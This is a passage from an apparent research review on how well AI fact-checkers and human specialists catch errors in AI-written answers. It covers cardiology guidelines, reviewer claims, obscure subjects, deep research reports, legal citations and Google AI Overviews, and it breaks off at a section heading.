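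The same system did much better on published sets of health and science claims when its collection contained the documents that settle them:

| Test set | Share of its source documents in the collection | False claims found |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 90% | 81% |
| SciFact-Open | 81% | 79% |
| HealthVer | 42% | 38% |
| CovidFact | 14% | 34% |

These sets differ in other ways, so the missing documents may not explain the whole gap. But SciFact's claims come from research abstracts, so a document that settles each one usually exists, while a claim from a chatbot's answer may have no such document.

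### Near-misses in cardiology

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) turned four European Society of Cardiology guidelines into 627 records and checked the records by hand. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, then split the answers into claims and compared each claim with five passages from the guidelines. The researchers ran this test three times with each of four search set-ups.

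GPT-4.1-mini rejected 606 claims. On inspection, 284 (47%) contradicted the guidelines, 235 agreed with them, and 87 followed another source or a different version of the guideline. False rejections are harmful because the system rewrites every claim the verifier rejects. Among the rejected claims that remained in final answers, 49 were genuine errors, and rewriting had introduced 17 of these.

To estimate false acceptances, Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 re-judge 300 claims that the first verifier had accepted, and it rejected 11. One internist then reviewed 100 of the 300 without seeing any AI verdict. The 100 comprised all 11 disputed claims and 89 chosen at random from the other 289. She found 3 errors among the disputed claims (27.3%) and 2 among the rest (2.2%). A plain 5 in 100 would overstate the problem, because the sample contains too many disputed claims. Weighting each group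 by its share of the 300 gives

(289/300) × (2/89) + (11/300) × (3/11) ≈ 0.032

or 3.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. Applied to all 14,274 accepted claims, that is about 450 errors.

The 3.2% miss rate is the share of accepted claims that are wrong, which is not what the MedExpert result measures. It is low mainly because GPT-5.4 was usually right. If the verifier caught 284 wrong claims and let about 450 through, it caught roughly 39% of the wrong claims, though the interval allows anything from 23% to 75%. By the same estimate, about 5% of all claims were wrong before checking, so accepting every claim would have given a miss rate of 5%.

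All five errors that the internist found were small departures from the guidelines:

- Two answers put the threshold for an atrial high-rate episode, a burst of rapid beats in the heart's upper chambers, at 175 beats per minute. The guideline says 170.
- One claim excluded 130 mmHg from a blood pressure target that includes it.
- One upgraded a recommendation from Class IIa, which means that doctors should consider a treatment, to Class I, which means that the guideline recommends it.
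- One extended advice on low-risk exercise to people with additional genetic variants.

Errors like these are hard to catch because the claim and the correct passage are almost identical. A search for the claim about 175 beats will probably bring up the passage about 170, which matches the claim except for one digit. A search for an invented treatment would find no such match. The wrong value is also medically plausible, so general knowledge doesn't help to detect it. Masimov and colleagues estimate that a simple program comparing numbers and recommendation wording with the source would have caught four of the five errors. They haven't built it, and it would be less reliable in cases like the ibuprofen dose, where the numbers differ although the claim may be right.

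Most of the errors the verifier caught were also near-misses. Of 59 distinct errors, 25 were wrong numbers and 14 changed the strength or logic of a recommendation. Only 6 were citations of the guideline for something it does not contain.

### Which claims a specialist should read

Accepted claims that the second judge disputed were wrong about twelve times as often as the others, so a specialist with little time should start with them. If the sample is representative, the second judge would dispute about 520 of the 14,274 accepted claims, and a specialist who read those would find about 140 errors. About 310 more errors would remain among the nearly 14,000 claims that both models accepted, so agreement between the models is a poor reason to skip a claim. The 27.3% error rate for disputed claims comes from just 11 claims, and its 95% interval runs from about 10% to 57%.

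The second judge labelled a fourth error "unverifiable", a label that Masimov and colleagues did not count as a dispute. If claims with this label had also gone to the specialist, four of the five errors would have been caught, but the specialist would have had to read an unknown number of correct claims too.

Agreement between search set-ups helps identify which rejected claims are actually wrong. Claims that the verifier rejected with all four set-ups were wrong 56% of the time, compared with 26% for claims it rejected with only one.

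### What retrieval adds

A verifier can search for evidence, which can fail in many ways, or rely on the model's memory. *CLAIMGATE* (Forcha, Kaje Kusumadhara and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. Its system runs on a desktop computer and listens to a conversation. It picks out claims about law or medicine, looks up the official rule, and labels each claim supported, contradicted or not covered. A serious error is calling a true claim false or a false claim true. The researchers wrote the test claims themselves, 141 about traffic stops and 148 about allergies.

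| Claims | Evidence | Correct labels | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic stops | Model's memory | 59.6% | 20 |
| Traffic stops | Official rules | 80.1% | 5 |
| Allergies | Model's memory | 56.1% | 20 |
| Allergies | Official guidance | 87.8% | 5 |

When the model checked allergy claims without retrieval, most of its serious errors were true claims that it marked false because the guidance was recent. In 2023, for example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention revised its advice on flu vaccination for people with egg allergies.

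Part of the improvement comes from how the system prompts the model. The model restates the claim, quotes the deciding words of a rule and marks whether the two match. Ordinary code then turns the result into a label, so the model never gives a verdict itself. When Forcha and colleagues asked the same model for a verdict directly, with the same retrieval, accuracy on traffic claims barely changed (78.7%), but serious errors rose from 5 to 13. Most of these were true claims that the model labelled false, often because they contained a negation such as "can't" or "don't need".

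Because the system is cautious, it caught only 39 of the 59 false traffic claims, while the model working from memory caught about 44. Failed searches explain some of the shortfall. They preceded 13 of the system's 23 wrong "not covered" labels. Serious errors have more to do with how the model reads the rules than with whether it finds them. When the researchers gave the model the right rule every time, accuracy rose to 85.8%, but it still made 7 serious errors. In the normal set-up, it once accepted a claim that the speed limit in a Texas alley is 30 miles per hour while quoting a rule that sets it at 15.

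These claims are short and cleanly worded, and no clinician has reviewed the allergy labels. Real conversations would probably produce more errors.

### Reviewers' claims about papers

*Peerify* includes a test in which the verifier receives a claim from a review of a machine-learning paper, along with the full manuscript, so failed retrieval can't explain its errors. The verifier labels each claim as supported, partially supported, not supported or not determined. Two annotators labelled 300 claims by hand and almost always agreed (a kappa of 0.96).

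The most accurate model chose the same label as the annotators, out of four possible labels, for 37.7% of these 300 claims. Random guessing would match the annotators on 25%, and answering "partially supported" every time would match them on 35.7%, because they gave that label to 107 claims.

The accuracy of 0.38 probably understates how well the models read a paper. Accuracy on four labels is a harsh measure, since answering "partially supported" instead of "supported" counts as a complete miss. The annotators may also have used evidence that the verifiers lacked. The 300 claims come from a set whose original labels rest on the authors' replies to their reviewers, and the hand-made labels have a similar distribution, with 36% of claims partially supported compared with 39% in the original set. When *Peerify* labelled claims from the manuscripts alone, only 12% were partially supported.

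Two easier tests support this. The best verifier reached 0.536 on 175 claims for which the replies and the manuscript led to the same label. It reached 0.866 on statements extracted from the papers, which are all supported by construction.

The researchers also examined 150 errors that verifiers made on these extracted statements with retrieval. In 55% of them, the verifier had the right passage but did not mark the statement as supported because some detail, such as an exact count, was missing. Failed searches caused another 36%, and in the rest the program could not parse the verifier's output. Judging whether a small difference matters often takes knowledge of the field, and verifiers got this wrong both by overlooking important differences in cardiology and by rejecting statements over unimportant ones here.

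### Subjects with few documents

Accuracy also depends on how much people have written about a subject. Facts that appear in only a few documents are called long-tail knowledge. In 2023, Min and colleagues found that chatbots made more unsupported claims about little-known people, and other researchers linked a model's accuracy on a fact to the number of training documents that support it.

Newer models still show the pattern. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) asked three language models about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. They ranked the subjects by Wikipedia page views and divided them into three groups with equal total views, so the most-viewed group of rivers has only 81. A small model checked each claim against the subject's Wikipedia article. The table shows factual precision for GPT-5 and for Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model.

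| Subject | Model | Best known | Middle | Least known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | GPT-5 | 74% | 63% | 50% |
| Rivers | Llama 3 8B | 58% | 42% | 25% |
| Disasters | GPT-5 | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| Disasters | Llama 3 8B | 72% | 70% | 43% |
| Cars | GPT-5 | 77% | 72% | 63% |
| Cars | Llama 3 8B | 53% | 48% | 32% |

Braslavski and colleagues left out subjects with very short articles, so the most obscure ones are missing from these figures.

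A falling score can mean that the model makes more mistakes or that the verifier finds less evidence. To separate the two, Braslavski and colleagues compared the river lengths in the answers with those in Wikidata, without using a verifier. Llama's average error rose from 7% for the best-known rivers to 63% for the least known, and GPT-5's from 10% to 17%. So the models really do know less about obscure rivers. But for the middle group, GPT-5's average error was only 4%, even though its factual precision there was 11 points lower than for famous rivers. Length is a single fact, but the mismatch suggests that part of the drop in the score comes from the checking. (Even this comparison depends on its source: Wikidata listed the Chicago River as 1.6 miles long, and Wikipedia as 156.)

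The effect of popularity also varies between models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested Llama 4 Scout on subjects in three popularity groups and found a precision of 51% to 54% in all of them. The model still performed poorly, producing less than 9% of the expected facts in each group.

Retrieval also works less well on rare subjects, where models remember least and it ought to help most. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) describes a system that looks up facts to answer questions about images. It answered 74.3% of questions correctly when the subject's Wikipedia page had over 10,000 views a month, and 41.2% when it had under 100. In 26% of the 1,200 failures examined, the subject was missing from the collection, and in another 12% it was there but the search missed it. A larger collection could fix the first problem, and a better search program could fix the second. Adding documents alone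 may not be enough, because search programs are systematically worse at finding rare subjects, according to *With Argus Eyes* (2026).

### "No evidence" and "false"

FActScore and VeriScore lower an answer's score for a true claim if the evidence for it is missing. This affects obscure subjects most, because their articles are short. For example, GPT-5 wrote that Tropical Storm Edouard brought heavy rain and local flooding. The verifier found no support for either claim in the storm's Wikipedia article, but it found support for both when Braslavski and colleagues added other Wikipedia pages from a search. It found support for the claim that the storm never reached hurricane strength only when they also added pages that link to the storm's article.

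Adding pages also introduces errors. GPT-5's measured factual precision on the best-known disasters fell from 88% to 76% when search results were added, even though extra pages don't remove the support a claim already had. The verifier reads only the five best-matching paragraphs, so text from the new pages probably displaced useful paragraphs or caused the verifier to misjudge claims.

The choice of source can reverse a ranking. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compares methods for training models to make fewer false statements. Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the biography claims that a web search supported. Two of the methods, FactGRPO and FLAME, scored above the model they were meant to improve when Wikipedia was the source, but below it when web evidence was used.

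In the reviewed subset of MedExpert, GPT-5.4's "no evidence" label was almost no help in predicting whether a sentence was wrong. When Huang and colleagues counted the label as an error, GPT-5.4 flagged 38 more sentences, and 14 of them (37%) contained an error, compared with 34% of all sentences without a refuted claim. The "ambiguous" label, which marks conflicting evidence, was a somewhat better sign of error. Counting it as an error too added 25 sentences, and 12 of them (48%) contained an error.

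A third label, like "not covered" in CLAIMGATE, avoids counting claims as errors just because evidence is missing. A specialist may still have to determine whether those claims are true.

### When the verifier remembers the same mistake

A verifier without evidence must rely on what it learned in training, often from the same texts as the model that wrote the answer. Some verifiers do this on purpose to save money. Like FaStFact, *EAVer* (2026) skips the search when its confidence is high, but it makes one decision for all the claims about a subject. If it learned a false fact in training and has high confidence in it, it may never retrieve a source that would correct the error.

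Many correct documents outweigh a mistaken one when a subject is famous, but the only document about an obscure subject may be mistaken. A model may also mix up obscure places that share a name, such as the eight Colorado Rivers on English Wikipedia. A second model trained on the same pages is likely to confirm these errors.

Suppose that a verifier accepts half of the false claims in an answer because it learned the same mistakes from its training texts, and accepts 20% of the others through ordinary errors. It then accepts 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60%, of the false claims. Researchers who tested it by planting errors at random would measure a rate near 20%, because planted errors don't come from the training texts.

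*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers that rely on a model's memory alone. One simple method rates a claim as more likely to be true if the model assigns a high probability to its wording. This worked better the more popular the subject was, and failed on the rarest subjects. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the verifiers tested, had generated the claims about the rarest subjects, and a model tends to assign high probability to its own statements whether or not they are true. Asking the model to reason about a claim and then score it worked better on rare subjects, as did a small classifier that Vazhentsev and colleagues trained on the model's internal activity.

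Verifiers working from memory are sometimes more accurate than those given search results. Across nine sets of claims, GPT-4.1 working from memory ranked a random false claim as more doubtful than a random true one 84% of the time, while three much smaller models with Google results averaged 77.5%. Most of the nine sets don't focus on rare subjects, so these results are weak evidence of accuracy on rare facts.

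In the cardiology study, a second model often repeated the first one's mistakes. GPT-4.1-mini wrongly rejected 235 claims that agreed with the guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rejected 113 of them too. Both models come from OpenAI and saw the same passages, so either their training or the passages may have misled them. GPT-5.4 had also written the answers, so it is a poor choice for catching errors in its own knowledge. A judge that came from another developer and ran its own search should be less likely to make the same mistakes.

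## How well specialists check single claims in research reports

The verifier scores in the last section depend on labels that people supplied. GPT-5.4 found only about a quarter of the confirmed errors in MedExpert, but an error could be confirmed only if a clinician had noticed it. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested the people who supply such labels. They asked specialists to check claims from deep research reports, which are long literature reviews that AI agents write after searching the web. The researchers hid some claims whose answers they already knew among the others.

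### Hidden claims with known answers

The specialists were PhD students in fields such as control theory, education and public health, and each had published in the area they checked. Each wrote six research questions, which AI systems answered with reports, and then picked the three reports they felt most confident checking. The test set has 15 reports, which implies only five specialists. They checked about 40 claims per report, and their full pay depended on passing a hidden test.

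To make a false claim, the researchers took a real sentence from a report and put an error into it. They then only had to confirm that the change made the sentence wrong, which is much easier than verifying a sentence from scratch. They imitated errors that AI systems had made in a pilot study:

- One report credited two papers on antibiotic resistance with different findings, and the researchers swapped the papers.
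- Another put resistance genes in about one of every 1,000 soil bacteria, and they changed this to one in 300.
- A third listed perseverance among several factors linked to language learners' listening scores, and they made it the main factor.

For the true claims, the researchers chose narrow, cited sentences, such as those giving a single statistic. A language model checked each against its cited source, and then a person did. The test set contains 143 hidden claims, 120 false and 23 true. When the researchers later revealed the intended answers, the specialists accepted 99.3% of them.

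### What the specialists missed

Working alone, the specialists labelled 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%). Labelling every claim unsupported would have scored 84%, because 120 of the claims were planted errors. The specialists caught between 64 (53%) and 87 (73%) of those errors, depending on how many of the 23 true claims they labelled correctly.

Specialists would probably be more accurate on an ordinary report, because most of its claims are true. Of the test claims that weren't planted errors, 27% were unsupported. A specialist who accepts every true claim and catches 53% of the errors would be right on about 87% of such a set (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.53), while missing almost half of the errors. This assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as natural ones, which nobody has tested here.

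Readers of medical answers missed even more errors. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had medical professionals, students and AI researchers mark errors in each section of chatbot answers. Medical experts then ruled on the disputed sections, including those where only GPT-5 had reported an error. A single reader had found about 21% of the sections that ended up labelled as errors.

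Cecil and Freedman also had medical experts review sections of MedExpert that GPT-5 had flagged but the original clinicians had left unmarked. The experts judged 78% of these sections to contain an error. Some of the errors were too minor for the original clinicians' purposes, such as a detail about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis. Others could cause harm, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal after the procedure. A verifier scored against the original clinicians' labels would have been marked wrong for flagging these errors.

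### Letting an AI challenge the labels

The specialists did much better when they reviewed an AI agent's work, using a procedure that Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues call Audit-then-Score. A verifier checks the same claims as the specialists, and where it disagrees with the current label, it submits its verdict with reasons and evidence. An auditor, here the specialist, changes the label only if the verifier's case is stronger than the existing one. The researchers score the verifier after these changes and keep every version of the labels.

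The specialists went through three rounds, with stronger agents each time, without knowing how good the agents were. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to about 80%, then 85%, then 90.9%. The table shows the results of the first round.

| Specialist alone | Agent | Specialist after the audit | Hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
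| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

The agent alone was right on 104 claims (73%) and the specialists ended up right on 115 (80%), so they did more than copy it. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues report no comparison with specialists who re-checked their work without an agent, so some of the gain may come from looking at a claim twice.

The three audits together also took less time than the original, unaided labelling, which took 65.5% of the specialists' total time. This is because the number of claims that needed work fell from 621 in the first pass to 361, 247 and then 182 in the audits.

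### The checking agent

In the second and third rounds, the challenger was DeepFact-Eval, an agent the researchers built alongside the benchmark. It reads the whole report to work out what a sentence means, runs several searches and summarizes the documents it finds. It then queries each document for details the summary left out, and searches again if there is still not enough evidence. It judges each sentence as a whole, so a sentence with one unsupported part counts as unsupported.

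| Verifier | Underlying model | Accuracy on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-5 | 87.2% |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-4.1 | 83.4% |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten related claims at a time | GPT-4.1 | 76.3% |
| GPT-Researcher | GPT-4.1 | 69.1% |
| SmolAgents | GPT-4.1 | 68.8% |
| SAFE | GPT-4.1 | 55.9% |
| VeriScore | GPT-4.1 | 52.5% |

About 59% of the test claims are supported, so answering "supported" every time would score higher than both SAFE and VeriScore. These two tools read only search snippets, and the evidence for a technical claim is often scattered through a paper. They also split each sentence into atomic claims, and a single rejected claim failed the whole sentence. SAFE rejected 59% of the supported sentences. DeepFact-Eval is more accurate, but with GPT-4.1 it costs $1.16 per claim, or $0.21 when it checks claims in groups of ten, and a report can contain hundreds of claims.

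The comparison favours DeepFact-Eval because it had helped to revise the labels. When its verdict differed from a wrong label, a specialist could correct the label, but nobody reviewed the labels that differed from GPT-Researcher's or SAFE's verdicts. This advantage probably doesn't explain most of DeepFact-Eval's lead. SmolAgents had a similar advantage as the challenger in the first round, but still finished about 15 points behind with the same underlying model.

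### Do the labels drift toward the AI's errors?

People who review an AI's suggestions tend to adopt them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled texts on subjective questions. Those who saw a model's suggestions moved toward its answers. When the researchers scored the model against these labels, its F1 for some categories was up to 0.56 higher than against labels from unaided people.

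The effect also appears in fact-checking, where it depends on what the reviewer sees. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave crowdworkers 280 AI-written sentences on which an AI verifier had low confidence. On the sentences that the verifier got wrong, unaided workers were right 61.5% of the time. Workers who saw the verifier's search results and quotations did about as well (64.0%), but those who also saw its reasoning and verdict did significantly worse than unaided workers.

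The DeepFact specialists saw the agent's verdict and reasoning, which is the riskier format. In 23 cases the label was correct and the first agent's verdict was wrong, and the specialists kept the correct label in 19 of them. That is reassuring, but 23 cases are few, and a stronger agent's reasoning may be more persuasive when its verdict is wrong.

The main safeguard against bad revisions is the set of hidden claims, whose answers no challenger can change. If the revised labels get more of these claims wrong, the revisions are doing harm. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues plan to let AI agents do most of the future auditing and to have specialists re-audit when more than 5% of the labels have changed. They also tested a stricter rule that changes a label only if a specialist and an AI auditor both agree. It raised accuracy on the hidden claims from 86% to 88% in the second round but lowered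 it from 90.9% to 90.2% in the third, because it also blocked good corrections.

None of this deals well with mistakes that the specialist and the AI share. A verifier challenges a label only when it disagrees, so the hidden claims that both got wrong in the first round went unchallenged. These accounted for 16 of the 28 errors left after that round. Stronger agents in later rounds reduced the total number of errors to 13.

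The hidden claims may also miss the errors that matter most for drift, because planted errors don't come from texts that misled the AI. In one case, a report stated that some researchers train special models to judge long texts. DeepFact-Eval accepted this because the cited paper says so. A specialist looked up the work that paper describes and found that no such model had been trained. If the specialist had also stopped at the cited paper, the wrong label would have stood, and accuracy on the hidden claims would not have changed. The hidden claims would detect drift better if they included natural errors that AI verifiers had accepted and specialists had later caught.

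### When a claim has no settled answer

A hidden claim has a known answer, so specialists' mistakes can be identified. Many real claims are less clear. For *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) had experts with fact-checking experience judge about 300 claims from AI answers about politics and current events. The experts agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha 0.39, 95% interval 0.26 to 0.51). Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, but it works with any number of judges. If the experts called a fifth of the claims false, an alpha of 0.39 would mean that two of them agreed on about 80% of claims. In the same project, experts agreed more on whether an answer was politically neutral (0.72) than on whether a claim was true.

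Wilde and colleagues read the experts' reasons and found that most of the disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard. One claim was that "most states openly say" that the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Two experts can read the same speeches and votes and still disagree about whether a call for reform counts as saying this, and about how many such calls justify "most". More searching might not resolve their disagreement, and neither has necessarily made a mistake. But another answer included the claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, when some remained. An expert who marks that claim true has missed a fact or ignored the word "all".

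One way to tell the two cases apart is to show both experts the same evidence and ask again. In DeepFact's first round, specialists got 40 labels wrong that the agent had got right. They later corrected 32 of them, which suggests that most were plain mistakes. If the experts still disagree, the claim needs a clearer rule or a label of its own. Under NewsBench's rule, experts mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicts it, and mark ambiguous claims true.

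The AI judge in Wilde and colleagues' study reached a macro F1 of 0.69, the plain average of its F1 scores on true and false claims. It tended to reject claims that the experts had accepted. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 of these rejections and found 60% of them correct or defensible. After also counting the rejections that matched the experts' labels from the start, Wilde and colleagues conclude that about 85% of the judge's "false" verdicts were correct or defensible.

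The 60% figure shows that many of the judge's apparent errors were really problems with the label or the claim. It doesn't mean that the judge's "false" verdicts are 85% accurate, because it combines experts' mistakes with ambiguous claims. NewsBench counts an ambiguous claim as true, so rejecting one is still an error.

### Why agreed claims need checking too

When a verifier and an expert disagree, researchers often ask a third party to decide, then correct the labels and recalculate the score. The US Food and Drug Administration advises against this in its guidance on diagnostic tests, where the same problem arises. The recalculated score can only stay the same or rise, because disagreements can become agreements but nobody re-examines the agreements. The score would rise even if the third party decided by flipping a coin. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of the methods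 for such cases, also notes that experts usually advise against the practice because it gives biased estimates.

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues used this method when they tested DeepFact-Eval on older benchmarks. On SciFact, it matched 159 of 188 labels (84.6%). After they reviewed only the 29 disagreements, their estimate of its accuracy rose to 94.7%. Deciding those 29 by coin flip would have raised the estimate to about 92% on average, so most of the rise is not evidence of DeepFact-Eval's accuracy. Blinded experts reached a decision on ten of the disagreements and preferred the original label in six of them.

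The FDA gives an example with 220 patients. A new test and an old one agree on 211 of them, and a definitive test shows that the new one was right in eight of the nine disagreements. Once those eight old results are corrected, the new test appears to be right for 219 patients (99.5%). It is right for only 212 (96.4%), because both tests were wrong about seven of the patients they agreed on.

Reviewing the disagreements can still show which side is right more often, if the reviewer is reliable and doesn't know whose verdict is whose. It can also expose bad labels. When Cecil and Freedman used only the labels on which all first readers agreed, 2% of GPT-5's error reports counted as correct. After medical experts ruled on the disputes, 90% did. The second figure is biased in GPT-5's favor, since its own reports helped decide which sections the experts reviewed, but a developer relying on the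 first would have discarded a useful verifier.

To estimate a verifier's accuracy, someone also has to check a random sample of the claims on which it and the expert agree. The internist in the cardiology study did something similar with claims that two AI models had both accepted.

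## Checking whether citations support legal answers and search summaries

DeepFact's specialists often had to search for evidence before judging a claim. If an answer cites a source for each claim, a checker can start from that source instead. But a citation can fail in several ways, and most automatic checks cover only some of them.

### Five questions about a citation

Suppose that an AI system writes, "A tenant may withhold rent while the heating is broken, and the landlord may not evict her for it," and cites page 121 of an invented case, *Alvarez v. Stone*. A careful checker would ask five questions:

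| Question | What the checker finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | A court did decide *Alvarez v. Stone* | Pass |
| Does the reference lead to it? | The volume and page number belong to that decision | Pass |
| Does it contain what the answer attributes to it? | Page 121 allows tenants to withhold rent while the heating is broken | Pass |
| Does it support all of the claim? | The decision does not mention eviction | Fail |
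| Is it a good authority? | A higher court overruled it two years later | Fail |

A tenant who relied on this sentence could lose her home. A good splitter would put the eviction point in its own claim, so a verifier could see that the case doesn't support it. Splitting doesn't reveal that a higher court overruled the case, because that information is in a different document.

Researchers group these questions differently. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of Chinese legal research reports, scores whether a cited law or case exists, whether the report describes it faithfully and whether it applies to the claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper about health information, adds the question of whether a source is adequate for what the reader intends to do, which depends on factors such as a study's age, design and patients.

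Nonexistent sources have received the most attention since 2023, when a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, count more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. They also gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models. Around 25% of the early models' citations matched no case or had the wrong case name. That share fell to 1.2% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o but was 6.6% for GPT-5.1.

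A database lookup catches most of these errors, but not a citation to a real source on an unrelated subject. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to cite papers in answers about rare diseases. It gave 577 identifiers for papers in PubMed, an index of medical research. Only 34 (6%) didn't exist, but 455 (79%) belonged to unrelated papers.

### Right case, wrong page

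In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested whether models notice when a real case doesn't support the sentence citing it. He took citations from US court opinions and legal briefs and changed either the case or only the page number. He gave fourteen model configurations the sentence along with the text of the cited page, or of the full case if the citation gave no page.

The models caught 93% to 100% of the citations to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. In one example, the sentence quoted a rule that courts must analyze statements in context, and the substituted page was about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and attributed to the page a sentence that isn't on it. About two-thirds of the wrong pages that GPT-5 accepted came with a similarly invented justification.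 In 92% of GPT-5's misses where the sentence contained a quotation, the quoted words were missing from the page, so an ordinary text search would have caught most of those.

Verma also tried instructing the models to check the specific page. On court opinions, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort then caught 73% of the wrong pages, up from 60%, but it also wrongly flagged 20% of valid citations, up from 13%. Some of the apparent misses may be correct, because another page of the same case can support the same point. Legal analysts who reviewed a small sample disagreed with the intended labels in 12% to 16% of cases.

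Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 search tools and 1,300 excerpts, most of them from real briefs into which they had inserted errors. It caught 84% of the errors overall but only 53% of the wrong page numbers, partly because free legal databases often lack page numbers. Its F1 was 55%, which implies that only about 41% of its flags were correct. (AI-written proofs have a similar problem when they cite a real theorem that doesn't establish what the proof needs.)

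### A legal audit with two human annotators

*GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes legal answers and checks its own citations. A search program fetches eight passages, and a model writes a short memo that cites a passage for each claim. The same model then checks the memo in a separate session, where it can't see its earlier reasoning. It splits the memo into claims and labels each one supported, partially supported, unsupported or miscited.

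GANDR reached the right conclusion on 71.9% of 185 legal questions, and 70.8% of its answers also had citations that all led to retrieved passages. A rival set-up with two agents, in which one gave the other invented labels for its sources, reached the right conclusion on 58.4% of questions, but only 21.6% of its answers also had valid citations. The audit is meant to check whether each passage supports the claim attached to it, which these percentages don't measure.

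To test the audit, Qian and colleagues had two law-trained annotators label 148 claims without seeing the tool's labels. The annotators agreed with each other on 131 (a kappa of 0.85), and these became the reference labels. The published scores imply the following counts, where a claim "needs attention" if its label is anything other than "supported":

| | Annotators: needs attention | Annotators: supported | Total |
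|---|---|---|---|
| Tool: needs attention | 77 | 19 | 96 |
| Tool: supported | 11 | 24 | 35 |
| Total | 88 | 43 | 131 |

The tool's precision is 77/96, or 0.80, and its recall is 77/88, or 0.875. Yet its choice among the four labels matched the annotators' on only 45.8% of claims, with a kappa of 0.275. Precision and recall can be high despite this because they treat the three unfavourable labels as one. If the tool labels a claim "miscited" and the annotators label it "partially supported", the flag counts as correct even though the label is wrong. The tool gave the right label to only 36 of the 77 claims it rightly flagged.

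The labels also overlap, since a claim that cites the wrong rule is unsupported by that rule too. The label matters little if a lawyer will read every flagged claim anyway, but it matters more when a program has to choose between finding another source, narrowing the claim and deleting it.

Even the tool's flags are less reliable than its scores suggest. Qian and colleagues sampled 37 claims for each of the tool's four labels, so three-quarters of the sample were claims the tool had flagged. With so many doubtful claims in the sample, flagging every claim would have given an F1 of 0.80, close to the tool's 0.84. The claims that the tool passed are more informative. Of those 35 claims, 11 needed attention (31%, with a 95% interval of 19% to 48%).

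Suppose that in ordinary use the tool passes 80 of every 100 claims and flags 20, and that its passes and flags are as reliable as in the test. About 25 of the passed claims and 16 of the flagged ones would need attention, so the tool would catch 16 of the 41 claims that need it, or 39%.

The audit also worked badly when used to decide automatically whether to release an answer. When Qian and colleagues required it to verify 95% of an answer's claims before release, the system rewrote almost every answer, and the rewrites got worse with each round. The share of answers with a correct conclusion and valid citations fell from 70.8% to 48.1%.

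The test can't reveal claims that the splitter dropped, because the annotators labelled only the claims on the tool's list. If the splitter had extracted the rent claim from the *Alvarez* sentence and dropped the eviction claim, the annotators would have seen one well-supported claim and agreed with the tool. The eviction claim would not appear in the table above, so recall would stay the same. To find dropped claims, someone has to compare the list with the original answer.

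### Google's AI Overviews

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, made that comparison for the AI-written summaries Google shows above its search results. Between March 13 and April 21, 2026, they ran 55,393 trending searches and collected 7,583 summaries. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the summaries into claims, replaced pronouns with names and removed duplicates.

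Two annotators read 100 of the summaries alongside the lists. Only 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims were faulty, but 273 facts were missing, so the splitter had found about 83% of the facts it should have. If GANDR's splitter missed the same share of claims, and the missing claims were as likely to need attention as the ones it found, the audit's recall in the test would drop from 0.875 to about 0.73.

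Grok then compared each of 98,020 claims with the full text of all the pages that the summary cited.

| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | The cited pages support the claim directly | 84.6% |
| Vague | They support it in broader or less precise terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | They conflict with one another | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | They contradict the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | None of them mentions it | 7.0% |

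One claim labelled "incorrect" was that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. According to the cited pages, the spacecraft loops around the Moon without entering orbit.

The share of unsupported claims, 11% across the last three rows, may be too high. The program couldn't read social media pages, and 5,658 of the incorrect or omitted claims came from summaries that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages had also often changed by the time the program read them.

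To validate the verifier, two annotators checked 20 claims for each label and agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts. One error was among the "clear" claims and one among the "vague" ones. These two labels cover 89% of the real data but only 40% of the sample, so Xu and colleagues weighted the results by how common each label is:

0.89 × 0.95 + 0.11 × 1.00 ≈ 0.956

The 95.6% figure is based on very few claims. One error among 20 "clear" verdicts is compatible with a true error rate from about 1% to 24%, and most of the data has that label. The annotators also judged each claim against the pages the verifier had listed as relevant. The verifier lists no pages for an "omitted" claim, so it is unclear how much the perfect score for that label shows.

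### Why search summaries score higher than legal answers

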